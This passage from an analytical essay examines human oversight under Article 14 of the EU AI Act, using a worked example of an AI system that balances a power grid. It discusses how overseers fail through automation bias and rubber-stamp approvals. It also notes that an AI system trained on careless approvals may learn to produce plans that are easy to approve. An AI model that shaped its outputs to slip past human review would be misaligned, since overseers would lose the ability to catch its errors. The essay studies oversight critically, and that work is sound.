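Errors by a good system are rare, so the test would have to be large. Suppose supervisors normally catch half of a system's errors and a new method might raise this to 70%. Detecting that improvement reliably takes more than 90 errors in each group. If the system errs in 1% of cases, each group must review more than 9,000 cases. Researchers could add errors to make the test smaller, but people who keep finding mistakes look harder for them. It would be better to use a small test with many errors to see whether supervisors can recognise them, and a longer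 one at the normal error rate to see whether they stay alert.

Researchers should weigh missed errors and mistaken overrides by the harm each would do. They should also repeat the test with harder cases and a stronger system. A method that works today but gets steadily worse as the system improves would need replacing before the next upgrade. Supervisors in a hospital or a control room might not notice the decline.

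## The European rule on human oversight

From December 2027, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the 2024 AI Act, will require human oversight of many AI systems, even if no one has tested whether the overseers can catch errors. Article 14 of the Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

### What the overseer must be able to do

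The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. The maker can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

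- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Some of these requirements are much harder to meet than others. Remaining aware of automation bias is a modest demand, since a radiologist can know about it and still accept a wrong suggestion. Interpreting an output correctly may be impossible if nobody understands how the system reached it. An overseer can reverse a refused benefit claim but not a blackout. The overseer must also be able to reject an output "in any particular situation", which is almost the opposite of the rule in aviation, where pilots must normally follow a collision-avoidance system's instructions.

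As an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their errors are independent, only 1% of false matches get through. But their errors may be correlated, because both are looking at the same two similar faces. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula for two checkers gives 3.7%. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

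### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It can also have a use listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification or serving as a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, whose own safety law must take similar requirements into account, and the Act excludes purely military systems.

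For infrastructure, coverage depends mostly on what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or optimising performance where safety is not involved, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, adds that the authorities must have designated the organisation using the system as a "critical entity". The same system used by a company without that designation would fall outside the infrastructure category.

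The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, shows how hard it is to decide which systems are high-risk. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. A system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance for the next 15 minutes, is not high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. The Commission reasons that the system has no direct link to potential harm. This is hard to reconcile with the amended Act if such a malfunction could endanger people.

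### Who must do what, and from when

The Act divides the work between the system's maker, or "provider", and the organisation that uses it, the "deployer". The maker must provide the means of oversight. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

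The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment of July 2026 set new dates without changing the wording of Article 14.

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including electricity supply and biometric identification | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
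| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |

The exemption for older systems also covers units sold after the deadline, as long as the maker lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before it and the design stays the same. This gives makers a reason to launch early and to put off redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer. The European Union also told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the Act's requirements. The Commission could limit Article 14 in this way, but only for products, not for the listed uses.

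Lawmakers justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards. Such standards matter because regulators presume that a maker who follows an officially recognised one has complied with the law. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the English version as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in August 2026, with public comment open until 7 October. A companion standard on logging was also unfinished in June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guideline on Article 14. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has called on the Commission to make the standard-setting process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

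### An AI system that runs a power grid

Suppose an AI system balances a power grid by matching the electricity that power stations supply to what customers use. It sends the stations new commands every four seconds and plans their output for the next hour. In trials it has caused fewer outages than the control-room operators who now supervise it, and it costs less to run. The maker sells it as a way to save money, but a bad command could cut off power to hospitals. It should therefore count as a safety component, and Article 14 would apply if the grid company is a critical entity.

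| Duty | What the operators can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Learn the system's tested limits; watch frequency, voltage and the load on each line | Recognise most bad commands before those readings change |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Learn about it in training | Know which of the system's outputs they are wrong to trust |
| Interpret the output | See which power stations the system is turning up or down | Follow why it chose that combination |
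| Disregard, override or reverse | Reject a plan for the next hour | Review each set of commands, or undo a blackout |
| Stop | Hand over to a fallback | Do so safely if the fallback is short of reserves |

An operator who needs a minute to judge a set of commands can check only one in 15. In an emergency there is no time to check any. European grids run at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and when a power station fails, the frequency at first falls by about

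50 × *L*/(2*H*) hertz per second.

Here *L* is the share of supply lost, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines could meet the whole demand. If the grid loses 10% of its supply and *H* is 5, the frequency falls by half a hertz each second. If protective equipment starts cutting off customers at 49 hertz, the system has two seconds to respond.

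The operators can check the plan for the next hour much better, because they can run it through a physical model of the grid to see whether any line would overload if another line or a power station failed. This check is independent and takes less skill than producing the plan. It could still miss an error if a faulty sensor gave the same false reading to the model and the AI.

Pressing the stop button can be unsafe if the company has cut the reserve its fallback needs. Suppose the fallback needs 1,500 megawatts of power stations on standby, but the AI needs only 800. If the company keeps only 800 to save money, pressing "stop" leaves the grid with 700 megawatts too little reserve. To be sure of halting in a safe state, the company has to keep paying for the larger reserve and give up part of the saving from using the AI.

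### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which laws often conflate. Control takes place before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews past events or sets policy, and it mainly detects failures, repairs the damage and gives people reasons to avoid further failures. It can prevent harm only if someone also has the means of control. By these definitions, much of what Article 14 calls oversight is control, including the power to override a command or stop the system.

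The distinction helps with the grid. Manheim and Homewood point out that engineers routinely automate systems that run too fast for a person to supervise, such as fuel-injector pumps, by setting strict limits in advance and having a program enforce them. The grid company could do the same with voltage, frequency and line loads. The operators would then oversee the system by studying its logs, investigating near-misses and changing the limits. As with run-time assurance in aircraft, a command within every limit could still be a mistake.

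It is less clear whether this arrangement would satisfy Article 14. The wording could allow it, because the overseer's abilities need only be appropriate and proportionate, and the maker may build in safeguards. DIN's draft also has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so its drafters evidently expect such cases. But if the final standard accepts automatic limits in them, it would be inaccurate to describe the result as a person approving each decision.

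### Does the law ask for something people cannot do?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight rest on a false assumption, because the evidence showed that people mostly could not do the oversight required. He thought such policies could be worse than useless, since they gave officials false confidence in flawed algorithms and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms caused.

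*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and ask the user to approve some of them. Users who face one request after another stop reading them closely. They also lose the skills they would need to step in, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would. Mitchell and colleagues say that laws describe what an overseer should be able to do but contain little about whether anyone realistically can do it at each decision. If developers train the system on users' approvals, careless approvals may teach it to produce plans that are easy to approve.

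Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise partway through a longer plan. This reply is fair and applies to the grid. Their evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Some of it comes from users' reports and early research on brain activity during essay writing, and the studies of doctors who used AI in colonoscopy had conflicting results.

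*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* (2026) observes that a machine that always takes over the same task, as a narrow system might, will erode that one skill. No remedy is certain, because people often have the most reason to use the machine that relieves them of the most work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. Simulator sessions could preserve grid operators' ability to run the fallback, but would not enable them to judge plans that were better than any they could have made.

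### Accountability and the right to stop

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that oversight, besides catching errors, makes someone answerable for the system and secures a right to stop it. The company has to put someone with authority in charge, keep the logs, and suspend a system it has reason to think is dangerous. None of this requires the operators to be better than the AI at balancing a grid. If the maker announces a fault or half a city loses power, the operators can switch to the fallback without knowing which command was wrong.

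This is a good reason to keep the stop button, even if operators rarely catch an error in time, but a weaker reason to hold the operator on duty responsible for the system's mistakes. An operator who had two seconds to respond could not have prevented the blackout. As with the Patriot shootdowns, more of the responsibility lies with the people who made earlier decisions, in this case about the system, its limits and its reserves. A right to stop the system also does not prevent the first catastrophic error, which may be over before anyone reaches the button.

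### Requiring proof that oversight works

Green proposed that government agencies should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they plan to use, and that the public should then review the case. Manheim and Homewood similarly want anyone who relies on a person in the loop to give a substantive argument that the arrangement works as built. Both proposals would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that tests of compliance will also have to examine the overseer's job, including whether the work is stimulating and tolerable.

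Organizations can get such evidence by planting known errors in the system's output and counting how many the overseers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of duties or more training. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that employers could use such data to monitor staff for other purposes, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer whose employer times each review can wait before clicking "approve".

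The grid company would have to plant the errors in a simulator, since a bad command on the real grid could cause a blackout. Suppose it plants 40 bad plans and the operators catch 26, or 65%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 80%. The company would also need to count the good plans the operators rejected. The planted errors may be easier to spot than the AI's own, because the people who invent them can include only mistakes they understand.

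DIN's draft standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, so some testing may become normal practice. However, DIN describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A maker's test with its own volunteers would reveal little about how a tired night shift at a particular grid company would perform. The grid company would have to repeat the test with its own staff, and again after each major update. If its operators then caught few of the bad plans, the company should stop counting their review as a safety measure and justify the system by its limits and fallback alone.
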